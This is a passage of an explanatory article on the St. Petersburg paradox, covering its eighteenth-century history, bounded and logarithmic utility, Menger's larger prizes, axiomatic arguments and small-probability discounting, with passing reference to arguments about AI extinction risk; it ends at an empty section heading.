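# The St. Petersburg paradox and arguments about infinite gains and losses from AI

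## The St. Petersburg game and the different things called infinite value

The St. Petersburg paradox is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns a coin-tossing game that pays only finite prizes but has an infinite expected value. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, so a player who follows it should pay any finite sum to play once, even though they will probably win only a few dollars. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. Its name comes from the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a solution in 1738. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether the reasoning is wrong and, if so, why. Similar reasoning, in which an enormous value makes up for a small probability, appears in Pascal's wager on the existence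 of God and in recent arguments about whether to build advanced artificial intelligence.

### Expected value and utility

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a survey of the decision theory behind Pascal's wager, gives the example of a coin flip that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The expected value of the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1), or $4.50. Declining is worth nothing, so a player who maximizes expected value should take the bet.

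The $4.50 is an average that no single toss pays. Someone who took the bet many thousands of times would end up with close to $4.50 per toss. Decision theorists used to justify the rule with this long-run argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the argument has somewhat fallen out of favour, and the other way to defend the rule is to derive it from axioms about consistent preferences.

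Dollars are a poor measure of how much an outcome matters. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), the English translation of his 1738 paper, gives the classic illustration. A very poor man has a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal probability. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000 and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Both can be right because the same amount of money matters more to the poor man than to the rich one. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, either for the agent or according to a moral theory, and expected utility is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. In the standard theory, every outcome's utility is a real number, so no outcome is infinitely good or infinitely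 bad.

### The game

The player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and receives 2^n dollars, where n is the number of tosses.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Chance of winning this much or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | 93.75% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 | 99.9% |
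| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | $1,048,576 | $1 | 99.9999% |
| n | 1/2^n | 2^n dollars | $1 | 1 − 1/2^n |

Each additional toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every row adds one dollar to the expected value. There are infinitely many rows, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... exceeds every finite number.

A shorter argument also shows that the game has no finite expected value. Suppose that value is x. Half the time, the first toss lands heads and the game pays $2. The other half, it lands tails and the player faces the same game with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (½ × 2) + (½ × 2x) = 1 + x, which is impossible for any finite x.

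Most players win very little, since the prize is at most $4 three times in four. Chen and Wang (2024) remark in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that few people would pay more than $20 to play. Even at that price, the player loses money 15 times in 16. Repeating the game doesn't help as it did with the $10 bet, because the average winnings never settle on a figure. They rise by about a dollar each time the number of plays doubles, as rarer jackpots come in.

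The St. Petersburg game is an apparent counterexample to a rule that most people find sensible for ordinary bets, because following the rule would mean selling everything one owns to play a game that will probably pay $2 or $4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out, this is not a paradox in the strict logical sense, since nobody has derived a contradiction.

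### From a die to a coin

Nicolaus Bernoulli described his first version of the game, which used a die, in a letter of 9 September 1713 to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. B throws the die until a six comes up. A then pays B 1 coin if it took one throw, 2 coins if it took two, 4 if it took three, and so on, doubling with each extra throw. Bernoulli asked what B's expectation was worth. Montmort's reply, which Richard Pulskamp translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), missed the point. Montmort wrote that the problem had "no difficulty" and that one had only to sum a series, but he did not sum it.

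Bernoulli then calculated B's expectation, x, by much the same shortcut as above. B has one chance in six of winning a coin at once, and otherwise faces the game with its prizes doubled, so x = (1 + 10x)/6. This equation does have a solution, −1/4, which is absurd for a game that only ever pays out. Bernoulli read the negative number as a sign that the expectation was "more than infinity". A modern reader would say that the algebra wrongly assumed x was finite. Montmort kept promising to look into the matter, and in December 1716 he described himself as "absent-minded and lazy" and asked for more time.

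Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, introduced the coin in a letter to Nicolaus on 21 May 1728. Cramer's prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half the modern ones, so each possible outcome adds half a coin to the expected value, which is still infinite. Cramer observed that no person of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play. Nicolaus put the puzzle to Daniel, who was then working in St. Petersburg. Daniel wrote in his paper that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

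These letters already contain most of the later replies. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli each argued that the more money someone has, the less additional money matters to them. Nicolaus thought that people should count very small probabilities as zero, though he admitted that he could not say how small. In 1732 he told his cousin Daniel that the theory was ingenious but "does not solve the knot of the problem", because he had asked what price would be fair between two players, and Daniel had worked out what the game was worth to one of them. Daniel's published account of this letter is much milder than the letter itself.

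### Prizes in utility

The original puzzle can be resolved by assuming that people care less about the second million than the first. But in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that it returns if the prizes are raised enough to make up for the player's declining interest in money. The modern version measures the prizes in utility instead of money. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player gets a prize worth 2^n units on their own utility scale, so the expected utility is infinite by the same sum as in the original game.

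The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sharpens this version into three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The amount of utility that it is rational to pay for the game is higher than every finite amount.
2. The buyer knows that the game will actually deliver a finite amount.
3. It is not rational to knowingly pay more for something than one will receive.

The second claim is the hardest to give up. A coin could land tails forever, but the probability of that is zero, and the player would then win nothing, which is also a finite amount. Most proposed solutions are attempts to show that the first claim is false and the game's value is finite.

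The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover defended the first claim in 2006 with an argument whose individual steps are hard to fault. Suppose the game is called off if no heads has appeared by the tenth toss. This shortened game is worth 10 units. The full game pays the same whenever the shortened one pays anything, and pays more in the remaining cases, so it must be worth at least 10. The same reasoning applies to a game that stops at the eleventh toss, or the thousandth, so the full game is worth at least as much as any finite number. Someone who accepts this will probably have to drop the third claim, which creates another problem. James Joyce, a decision theorist, objected that a gamble with infinite utility is better than every one of its own payoffs, which is absurd for a bettor who values gambles only for what they pay. A player who valued the game this way and had just won a million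 units ought to hand them back for another turn, and do the same after the next win.

### What a finite bank can pay

Richard Jeffrey, an American decision theorist, dismissed the game, writing that whoever offers it is "a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank". Others had made the same complaint in the eighteenth century, and Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Nicolaus in January 1731 that one had to know how much the other player could pay.

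If the bank is limited, the game has a finite and fairly small value. Suppose the house can pay at most 2^L dollars, and pays exactly that whenever the first heads comes after toss L. The first L rows of the table still contribute a dollar each. The remaining cases have a combined probability of 1/2^L and pay 2^L dollars, so they add one more dollar, and the game is worth L + 1 dollars. A bank of a little over a million dollars makes it worth $21, and a bank of 2^40 dollars, or about $1.1 trillion, makes it worth $41. Doubling the bank adds only one dollar, so even a bank with a dollar for every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10^80) would make the game worth about $267. Cramer's letter contains the same calculation with the smaller prizes. A ceiling of 2^24 coins gives 12 + 1 = 13, though Cramer set the ceiling at the point where more money would give no more pleasure.

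This removes the infinity, but the game is still somewhat odd. A player who pays $41 to play against the trillion-dollar bank loses money 31 times in 32. More than half of the game's value comes from prizes of over $2 million, which have a combined probability of about one in a million. Someone who thinks $41 is too much to pay for this game is objecting to the role of tiny probabilities, and that objection doesn't depend on infinity.

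Jeffrey's objection is strong against a game played for dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the bank doesn't need the cash beforehand, only a credible promise to raise whatever finite sum it turns out to owe, and that a central bank could simply issue the money. Jeffrey's answer was that "a crisp new billion billion dollar bill" would set off inflation and buy much less than its face value suggests. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the modern version of the game, which does not pay in money. The encyclopedia's entry suggests prizes from Robert Nozick's imaginary Experience Machine, which can produce any pleasurable experience its user wishes for, and the economist Robert Aumann suggested religious or aesthetic experiences, such as entering a monastery or climbing a mountain. Whether goods of this kind can go on improving without limit is a question about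 utility, not the bank's funds. And even a player who thinks the offer is almost certainly fraudulent, but gives it some chance of being genuine, still has an infinite expectation, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

Insurers and risk analysts find models with an infinite average loss useful, even though the total amount of money in the world is finite. In many of these models, the chance of a loss greater than x falls off roughly as 1/x^α, and the average is infinite when α is 1 or less. The St. Petersburg game is at the boundary, with an α of 1. Chen and Wang collect estimates of α from real losses, including 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Analysts can always get a finite average by capping the losses, but that average may depend heavily on the cap, just as the price of the St. Petersburg game depends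 entirely on how much the bank can pay.

### Four things that arguments run together

People who argue from very high stakes often say "infinite" without specifying what is infinite. At least four different things are called infinite or play the same role in these arguments, and arguments about AI use all four.

One is an infinite outcome, a single result that has infinite value. Salvation in Pascal's wager is the standard example. If God exists with probability p, then wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ plus something finite, which is infinite for any p above zero. This gives the wager its force, but it also has the strange result that a 0.9 chance of salvation and a 0.1 chance have the same expected utility, although anyone who wanted salvation would surely prefer the first. Hájek and Jackson also explain why the classical versions of expected utility theory exclude such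 outcomes. Those versions assume continuity, which means that if someone ranks three things from worst to best, some gamble between the worst and the best must be exactly as good as the one in the middle. Suppose the three things are nothing, $1 and salvation. A gamble with any chance of salvation is better than the dollar, and a gamble with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar.

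In the St. Petersburg game, by contrast, every outcome is finite, and only the expectation, the probability-weighted sum of the outcomes, is infinite. A simpler example, which follows from one in Chen and Wang, is to draw a number at random between 0 and 1 and pay its reciprocal. A draw of 0.5 pays $2 and a draw of 0.001 pays $1,000. Every prize is finite, but the average prize is infinite. The objection that nothing is infinitely good therefore works against Pascal's salvation but not against an infinite expectation. An objection to the St. Petersburg game needs either the stronger premise that there is a finite level of value that no outcome can exceed, or a reason to give the most extreme outcomes less weight than their probabilities suggest.

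Sometimes the expected value does not exist. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced the Pasadena game, in which the player again tosses a coin until the first heads, on toss n, and wins 2^n/n units if n is odd or loses 2^n/n units if n is even. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., which adds up to about 0.69. The same terms add up to half of that if they are reordered so that two losses follow each gain. They can be ordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity, because the gains alone sum to infinity and so do the losses. Nover and Hájek imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a new order. It would be odd if this changed the game's value, since the game is still the same.

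One could insist on adding the terms in the order of the tosses. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) defends the idea that order should matter, but it also describes a case, the Alternating St. Petersburg Game, in which restricting the order does not help. This could happen if, for example, a player wins 2^n units on odd tosses and loses 2^n on even ones. The terms are then 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, leaving the expectation undefined. An undefined expectation is a bigger problem than an infinite one, because an infinite expectation is higher than any finite one, while an undefined expectation is neither higher nor lower than anything.

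The last of the four is a finite but vast value with a tiny probability, such as one chance in a trillion of something worth a quadrillion units. The expected value is 1,000 units, so under the rule, this chance is better than a certain 999. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. Unlike in the other three cases, halving the probability halves the expected value, so evidence about the probability can still change the decision.

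Even so, a large enough finite reward can support the same conclusion as an infinite one. Hájek and Jackson show this with Pascal's own argument. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so there is a lowest probability among those who give God's existence any positive probability. A finite reward large enough to outweigh what a person gives up by wagering at that probability will also be large enough for everyone else in the group. A defender of the wager can therefore keep its conclusion without infinite value, provided that he can set the reward after everyone else has assigned a probability.

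## Diminishing returns and bounded utility

Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli proposed two of the early solutions to the St. Petersburg paradox. Both kept the rule of multiplying values by probabilities but changed the values, assuming that money has diminishing returns, so each additional coin adds less utility than the one before. A prize twice as large is then less than twice as good, so the growing prizes no longer make up for the shrinking probabilities, and the expected utility is finite.

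### Square roots and logarithms

In his letter to Nicolaus Bernoulli, Cramer admitted that his ceiling of 2^24 coins was not quite right, because 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. So he also tried a smoother assumption, that pleasure grows with the square root of the money, which makes 40 million coins twice as pleasing as 10 million. With his prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the expected utility is

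(1/2 × √1) + (1/4 × √2) + (1/8 × √4) + (1/16 × √8) + ...

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before it, and together they add up to about 1.71 units of utility. Because utility here is the square root of the amount of money, this is the utility of about 2.9 coins. In Cramer's letter, 2.9 coins is the sure payment that would be as good as the game, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 2.9 as the expected utility. Cramer thought 2.9 coins was closer to what people would pay than the 13 coins he got from the flat ceiling.

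Daniel Bernoulli derived his utility curve by assuming that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. One ducat then means as much to someone with 1,000 ducats as 100 ducats mean to someone with 100,000. If x is the person's wealth, a small gain dx adds utility of b × dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

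In the modern game, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, the nth prize has a utility of n × log 2. The expected utility is log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ...). The sum in brackets is 2, so the expected utility is 2 × log 2, or log 4. For a player who has no other money, the game is as good as a sure $4.

Bernoulli used prizes half as large and valued the game at 2 ducats for a player with nothing. He also accounted for existing wealth, which Cramer had ignored. The game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who owns 10, about 4 to someone who owns 100 and about 6 to someone who owns 1,000. Each doubling of the player's wealth adds roughly half a ducat, so a player would need a few hundred billion ducats for 20 to be a sensible price.

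The same curve explains why people buy insurance. Bernoulli described a merchant with 10,000 rubles' worth of goods at sea, at a time of year when five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 rubles and the expected loss is 500, so a merchant who cared only about expected money would never buy it. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it if the rest of his fortune is less than 5,043 rubles, and an insurer who owns more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it. This is good evidence that diminishing returns are more than a way to resolve the paradox.

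Diminishing returns are only a generalization about money, and Bernoulli allowed for exceptions. His example was a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. The prisoner will value a gain of 2,000 ducats more than a poorer free man would.

### Menger's larger prizes

Cramer's and Bernoulli's solutions work for the prizes in the original game, but they fail if the prizes grow fast enough. Karl Menger used this to attack the logarithmic solution in 1934. If utility is the square root of money, a game that pays $4, $16, $64 and so on has prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on in utility, and the expected utility is again 1 + 1 + 1 + .... If utility is logarithmic, the prizes have to grow much faster to make the expected utility infinite.

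| Utility of x dollars | Sure sum as good as the original game | Prizes that make the expected utility infinite |
|---|---|---|
| √x | about $5.83 | $4, $16, $64, $256, ... |
| log₂ x | $4 | $4, $16, $256, $65,536, ... |
| 100 − 100/x | $3 | none |

*Menger 1934 revisited* (Peters, 2011) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 statement of the general argument. If utility increases without limit as money increases, then for every whole number n there is some sum of money whose utility is 2^n. If the game pays that sum when the first heads comes on toss n, its expected utility is infinite, however slowly the utility of money rises. Chen and Wang point out that the player should prefer even a tiny fraction of such a lottery to any sure payment.

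Menger's argument is weaker than the original paradox as an argument about money. In the logarithmic row of the table, the tenth prize is a number of dollars with 309 digits, and the player has about one chance in 500 of winning at least that much, so Jeffrey's complaint about the size of the bank has even more force here. But the argument succeeds against the idea Menger was targeting, that diminishing returns are enough by themselves to keep expected utility finite.

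Peters thinks that Menger's case for bounded utility rests on mathematical errors. The logarithm of a player's wealth falls without limit as the wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility treats losing everything as infinitely bad and will not pay a price that might leave them with nothing. Menger and Arrow wrongly concluded that such a player would pay any finite price. The smallest prize in Menger's game is about 6.4 times the player's wealth, so the highest acceptable price is just under 7.4 times their wealth, most of which they would have to borrow. At that price, the player faces both an infinite expected gain and a chance of an infinite loss, so the expectation is undefined, which Peters treats as a reason not to play.

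Peters is right about the price, but logarithmic utility still implies implausible choices. The player would choose the game over a gift of a trillion dollars, or of any larger amount. They would also pay a price one cent below the limit, even though this would leave them with a single cent half the time. Peters himself says that real people would be ill-advised to follow the formula literally here. He interprets the formula as the long-run growth rate of a player's wealth, which makes sense only if the player can repeat the game many times.

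The limit on the price also comes from an implausible feature of the logarithm, which makes ruin infinitely bad. Even one chance in a trillion of ruin then outweighs any finite gain in utility. Bernoulli accepted something close to this, writing that a man who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton, however great may be the possible gain". His view is less extreme than it sounds, because he counted the ability to earn or beg as part of a person's fortune, so that only someone who starves to death has nothing. But people accept very small risks of death for ordinary benefits.

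### How a ceiling blocks the paradox

Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than 100 units of utility. Menger's method now fails at the seventh toss, which needs a prize worth 128 units. The first six prizes, from 2 to 64 units, contribute one unit each to the expected utility. The player has a 1/64 chance of getting past the sixth toss and can then win at most 100 units, so the remaining tosses add at most about 1.6 units, and the whole game is worth at most about 7.6. No other choice of prizes can produce an infinite expectation, because an expected value is an average and cannot be higher than the best outcome.

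Someone who maximizes expected utility and is willing to consider every possible gamble can rule out infinite expected utilities only if their utility is bounded. If utility has no upper bound, Arrow's method can always be used to find prizes that give a gamble infinite expected utility. Utility also needs a lower bound, because otherwise a St. Petersburg game with losses of 2, 4, 8 units of utility and so on would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

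Utility can be bounded even if every extra dollar adds something. On the scale in the last row of the table, $2 is worth 50 units, $4 is worth 75 and $1,000 is worth 99.9, and the total keeps rising without ever reaching 100. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the paradox notes that most people who have thought about it do not believe an additional dollar ever becomes completely worthless. This counts against Cramer's flat ceiling but not against bounded utility in general.

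A very high ceiling on utility, like a very rich bank, removes the infinite value but leaves most of the puzzle. With a ceiling of 2^60 units, the game is worth 61 units, and more than half of that comes from prizes that each have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being won. In *Lotteries and Menus*, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley (1976) argued that a modified game with bounded utilities can make valuing every dollar equally look just as absurd. He concluded that the paradox doesn't settle whether utility can be unbounded. Shapley (1972) had argued earlier, in *The Petersburg Paradox*, that the game doesn't even discredit valuing every dollar equally, because no rational person would believe the promised payoff.

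Shapley also thought that unbounded utility causes difficulty even without a lottery, when a person is just choosing from a menu. He illustrated this with a game called Blank Check. If more is always better, no number is the best one to write on the check. This is still true if utility approaches an upper limit without reaching it, but in that case a person who writes a large enough number could gain almost no utility by writing a larger one.

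### What the axioms imply

Arrow argued that a rational agent's utility should be bounded because a bound is needed to avoid the paradox. A stronger argument would derive the bound from principles that people accept for other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bound already follows from the standard systems of axioms for expected utility, including those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and of the statistician Leonard Savage. The entry's argument starts from continuity, the axiom that excludes infinitely valuable outcomes such as Pascal's salvation, and concludes that utility must be bounded.

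That conclusion doesn't follow, because a scale can have no highest point even though every value on it is finite, as with the whole numbers. Consider someone who values every dollar equally and ranks only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Their utility is unbounded, but their preferences satisfy continuity. For example, they regard a sure $2 as exactly as good as a gamble with about a one in a trillion chance of a trillion dollars and $1 otherwise. If the prize were larger, a smaller chance of winning it would make the gamble as good as the sure $2.

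The bound follows only if the axioms also apply to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. If utility is unbounded, one of these gambles is a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. Continuity requires some mixture of this game and $1 to be exactly as good as $2. But any mixture with a positive chance of the game has infinite expected utility, so it is better than $2, and a mixture with no chance of the game is just $1, which is worse. So unbounded utility, continuity and a complete ranking of these gambles cannot all hold.

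Savage's system includes such gambles. It requires a person to be able to rank all acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. When Savage published the system in 1954, he did not realize that it implies bounded utility. According to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993), the economist Peter Fishburn published the result in 1970, Savage acknowledged it in a footnote to his second edition, and Arrow found that similar axioms also imply bounded utility.

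Wakker thinks the fault lies in requiring a complete ranking. He weakened that requirement, kept Savage's other axioms and obtained a system in which utility can be unbounded. Acts in this system can have infinitely many consequences, as long as their expected utility is finite. One example is a coin game that pays $1, $2, $3, $4 and so on. It has no largest prize, but its expected value is only $2, and cancelling every prize above $20 would reduce that by about two thousandths of a cent. In the St. Petersburg game, by contrast, the prizes above any cut-off still have an infinite expected value. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) had already given axioms for ranking gambles under which every expected utility is finite but utility itself can be unbounded.

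*Utility need not be bounded*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a defence of this approach that compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves have no well-defined area, and mathematicians accept this instead of putting a limit on the real numbers. In the same way, some gambles may have no expected utility. A commenter replied that many people give some positive probability to being offered such a gamble and have preferences about it, so a theory that excludes the case gives them no guidance.

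This is a fair reply. Leaving a gamble out of the ranking avoids a contradiction in the theory, but someone who might face the gamble still has to decide what to do.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) give a more practical argument against the preferences behind the paradox in *Infinite Prospects*. They imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg game in exchange for hers. The trip to meet the stranger costs $50, so Lin expects to come out $50 ahead and sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the coin in the stranger's game first landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes the stranger's ticket worth $16. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know, is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer.

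Lin would have refused to swap whatever the result, because every possible prize is finite. She was therefore certain to do worse than if she had stayed at home. If her utility had a ceiling, her own ticket would have a finite value, and she would swap it for some results of the second game.

Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to Lin's violation of the principle that if one option is better than another whatever the answer to some question turns out to be, it should be better before the answer is known. Savage's axioms include this principle for questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it apply equally to questions with infinitely many. Some philosophers would reply that Lin makes a reasonable choice at each moment, and that rationality doesn't require her choices at different times to fit together. But this reply would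 also undermine the same argument for Savage's version, so someone who relies on that argument can't use this reply.

This argument for a bound seems better than the derivation from Savage's axioms, because it identifies something that goes wrong for someone whose utility is unbounded. A person who measures every outcome with an ordinary finite number, and is willing to rank every gamble, can satisfy Russell and Isaacs's principle only if their utility is bounded. The argument does not show that infinite value is impossible, and Russell and Isaacs say that their principle is compatible with infinite utilities.

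### Where the ceiling would be

Many economists accepted Menger's conclusion. Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism". Others resisted the conclusion, partly because it rules out the logarithm and other convenient formulas.

Robert Aumann used the examples of entering a monastery or climbing a mountain to show that the prizes need not be money. He also argued that utility should be bounded. As Lehmann summarizes the argument in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, if utility has no ceiling, then for any probability, however small, there is some prize so good that a person should trade a long and happy life for a gamble that offers that chance of the prize and otherwise kills them. Aumann found this very unreasonable, and most people would probably agree.

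The argument also suggests how to find the upper bound on a person's utility. Let death be worth 0 and a long, happy life be worth 1. Someone who would refuse to trade that life for a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, with death as the alternative, cannot consistently value any outcome at more than a million. Cramer similarly told Nicolaus Bernoulli that he could find out how much wealth would satisfy him by consulting himself, whereas nobody could say at what point a probability becomes zero.

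Lehmann notes a gap in Aumann's argument. If a long and happy life is infinitely valuable and nothing is better, then no one would give it up for any prize. This view requires abandoning continuity, which Lehmann thinks a rational person may do. His example is a patient who will die within weeks without an operation and would choose it however small its chance of giving them a long life. That attitude is understandable in a desperate case but harder to accept as a general view, because someone who held it would give up any amount of money to avoid the slightest additional risk of death.

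Even so, few people could say whether their own limit is one in a million or one in a billion. Doubling the ceiling adds only one unit to the value of the St. Petersburg game, but the choice of ceiling can matter much more for other gambles. One example is a one-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome that would be worth a quadrillion units if there were no ceiling. With a ceiling of a billion units, this chance is worth at most a thousandth of a unit. With a ceiling of a quadrillion, it is worth 1,000 units. A theory therefore can't settle whether to accept the gamble unless it gives a reason for choosing one ceiling over the other.

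The other main objection is that some goods do not seem to have diminishing value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of days in Heaven, since it is unclear why the millionth day should be worth less than the first. One response depends on what utility measures. If it only represents which gambles a person would accept, a bound implies that the person won't stake everything on a tiny enough chance of more days, which is reasonable for someone choosing for themselves. The later days could still be just as pleasant. If utility instead measures how good the days are, a bound implies that additional days eventually add almost nothing, and this needs a separate argument.

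A bound on utility is easiest to defend for a person's own consumption, and some economic models of AI assume one there. It is much harder to defend for moral value. Suppose the value of a rescue depends on the number of lives saved and can never exceed some ceiling. Past a certain number, saving another million people must add less value than saving a single person did at the start. Those million people have as much to lose as anyone else, and it is hard to see why their lives should matter less because others have already been saved. An agent near the ceiling would also reject enormous possible gains to avoid slight risks.

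Someone can have bounded utility for their own income and still think that the value of saving lives adds up without limit. For that person, a game that saves 2, 4, 8 and so on people with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has infinite expected moral value, and the diminishing value of money does not change this.

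## Ignoring very small probabilities

Small-probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero before computing expected value. Bounded utility instead limits how good an outcome can be and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) traces the discounting proposal to a letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation. Discounting works for any kind of prize. If a game saves 2, 4, 8 and so on people, ignoring the long runs of tails makes its expected value finite without assuming that the millionth life saved matters less than the first.

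### Where to put the threshold

Nicolaus took the idea from his uncle Jakob Bernoulli, who called an event morally impossible if its probability was too close to zero for anyone to notice the difference. Jakob wanted magistrates to fix the limit for courts of law. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, suggests that Nicolaus designed the game to find the limit for games of chance. Nicolaus proposed ignoring probabilities of 1/64 and below. With first prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ducats, this makes the game worth 2½ ducats. But he told Cramer that there is hardly more reason to count 1/100 as zero than 1/99.

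The French naturalist Buffon looked for the threshold in everyday life. According to the mortality tables of his time, the odds against a 56-year-old man dying within 24 hours were 10,189 to 1, and a man of that age who feels well does not worry about it. Buffon concluded in 1777 that people may disregard a probability of 1/10,000 or less. In the modern game, the first heads comes on toss 13 with probability 1/8,192, which counts, and on toss 14 with probability 1/16,384, which does not. Thirteen prizes remain and each contributes a dollar, so the game is worth $13. (The remaining probabilities add up to slightly less than one, and scaling them up to correct this adds about a sixth of a cent.)

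Neugebauer and Kosonen report several other thresholds, which give different prices by the same calculation.

| Proposed by | Probabilities to ignore | Last toss that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1/64 and below | 5 | $5 |
| Jean d'Alembert | 1/128 and below | 6 | $6 |
| Buffon | 1/10,000 and below | 13 | $13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | below 1/100,000 | 16 | $16 |
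| Nicolas de Condorcet | below 1/144,768 | 17 | $17 |
| Bradley Monton | below about 1 in 2 quadrillion | about 50 | about $50 |

Condorcet's figure is the difference in the risk of dying in one day between a 47-year-old man and a 37-year-old. Monton, a philosopher writing in 2019, chose roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row. His threshold is tens of trillions of times smaller than Nicolaus's, yet the game is only ten times as valuable under it. The choice of threshold matters far more for a single large prize. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people is worth 1,000 lives under Monton's threshold and nothing under Buffon's.

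The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Buffon inferred what people ought to ignore from what men of 56 do ignore, which works only if everyday reactions to risk are always rational. His account of everyday life is also doubtful. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks. A man of 56 may not think about dying today because he can do little about it, yet still fasten his seat belt. This matters for arguments about extinction from AI that count only sufficiently plausible outcomes, because anyone making them also has to specify how plausible an outcome must be.

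### What counts as one outcome

A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. After a good shuffle, the probability of any particular order is far below every threshold in the table, but one of them will occur. If each order pays a different prize, ignoring every improbable outcome means ignoring the whole bet.

The St. Petersburg game has a version of the same problem. The chance of needing more than 13 tosses is 1/8,192, the same as the chance of finishing on toss 13, and it is above Buffon's threshold. A player who treats "14 tosses or more" as a single outcome therefore has to count it, which makes the game's expected value infinite. Buffon's $13 depends on treating each number of tosses as a separate outcome. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the chance of going past any toss equals the chance of finishing on it.

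Kosonen considers a natural repair: treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. The St. Petersburg prizes then count as different outcomes, and the orders of the deck count as one outcome if they all pay the same. If every order pays a different amount, the agent can lower the threshold until at least one outcome is no longer ignored. Lowering the threshold fails only in cases such as an ideally sharp dart, where each point on the board pays a different prize and has a probability of zero.

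Even with the outcomes settled, the simple rule can rank the worse of two gambles higher. Suppose the threshold is 3%. Gamble A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, and gamble B gives 49% and 2%. B is A with one percentage point moved from the $10 prize to the $100 prize, so it is clearly better. But the rule ignores the $100 prize in both, which makes A worth $5.05 and B worth $5.00. The rule also treats a free ticket with a negligible chance of $1 million as worthless. To handle cases like the free ticket, Monton adds a separate principle that an option is better if it could turn out better and cannot turn out worse. He also notes that expected utility theory has a similar fault, because it gives no weight to a prize that has probability zero but is still possible.

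A more careful version, tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the threshold from each end. Most of the shuffled-deck bet still counts, since it lies in the middle of the ranking. With Buffon's threshold, the top cut falls partway through the fourteenth prize, and the St. Petersburg game is worth about $13.36 however one divides the outcomes. Gambles A and B now tie at about $5.11, and Kosonen breaks the tie by ordinary expected value, which favours B.

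Under tail discounting, whether an outcome counts depends on its position in the ranking of outcomes as well as its probability. Strangely, this means a tiny chance of an enormous prize does count if the agent also has a reasonable chance of something at least as good, because the enormous prize is then no longer at the end of the ranking. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise procedure for discounting leads either to verdicts like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences. Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite sure good and any probability above zero, that probability of a large enough good is better. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not avoid the dilemma.

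### A permission or a duty

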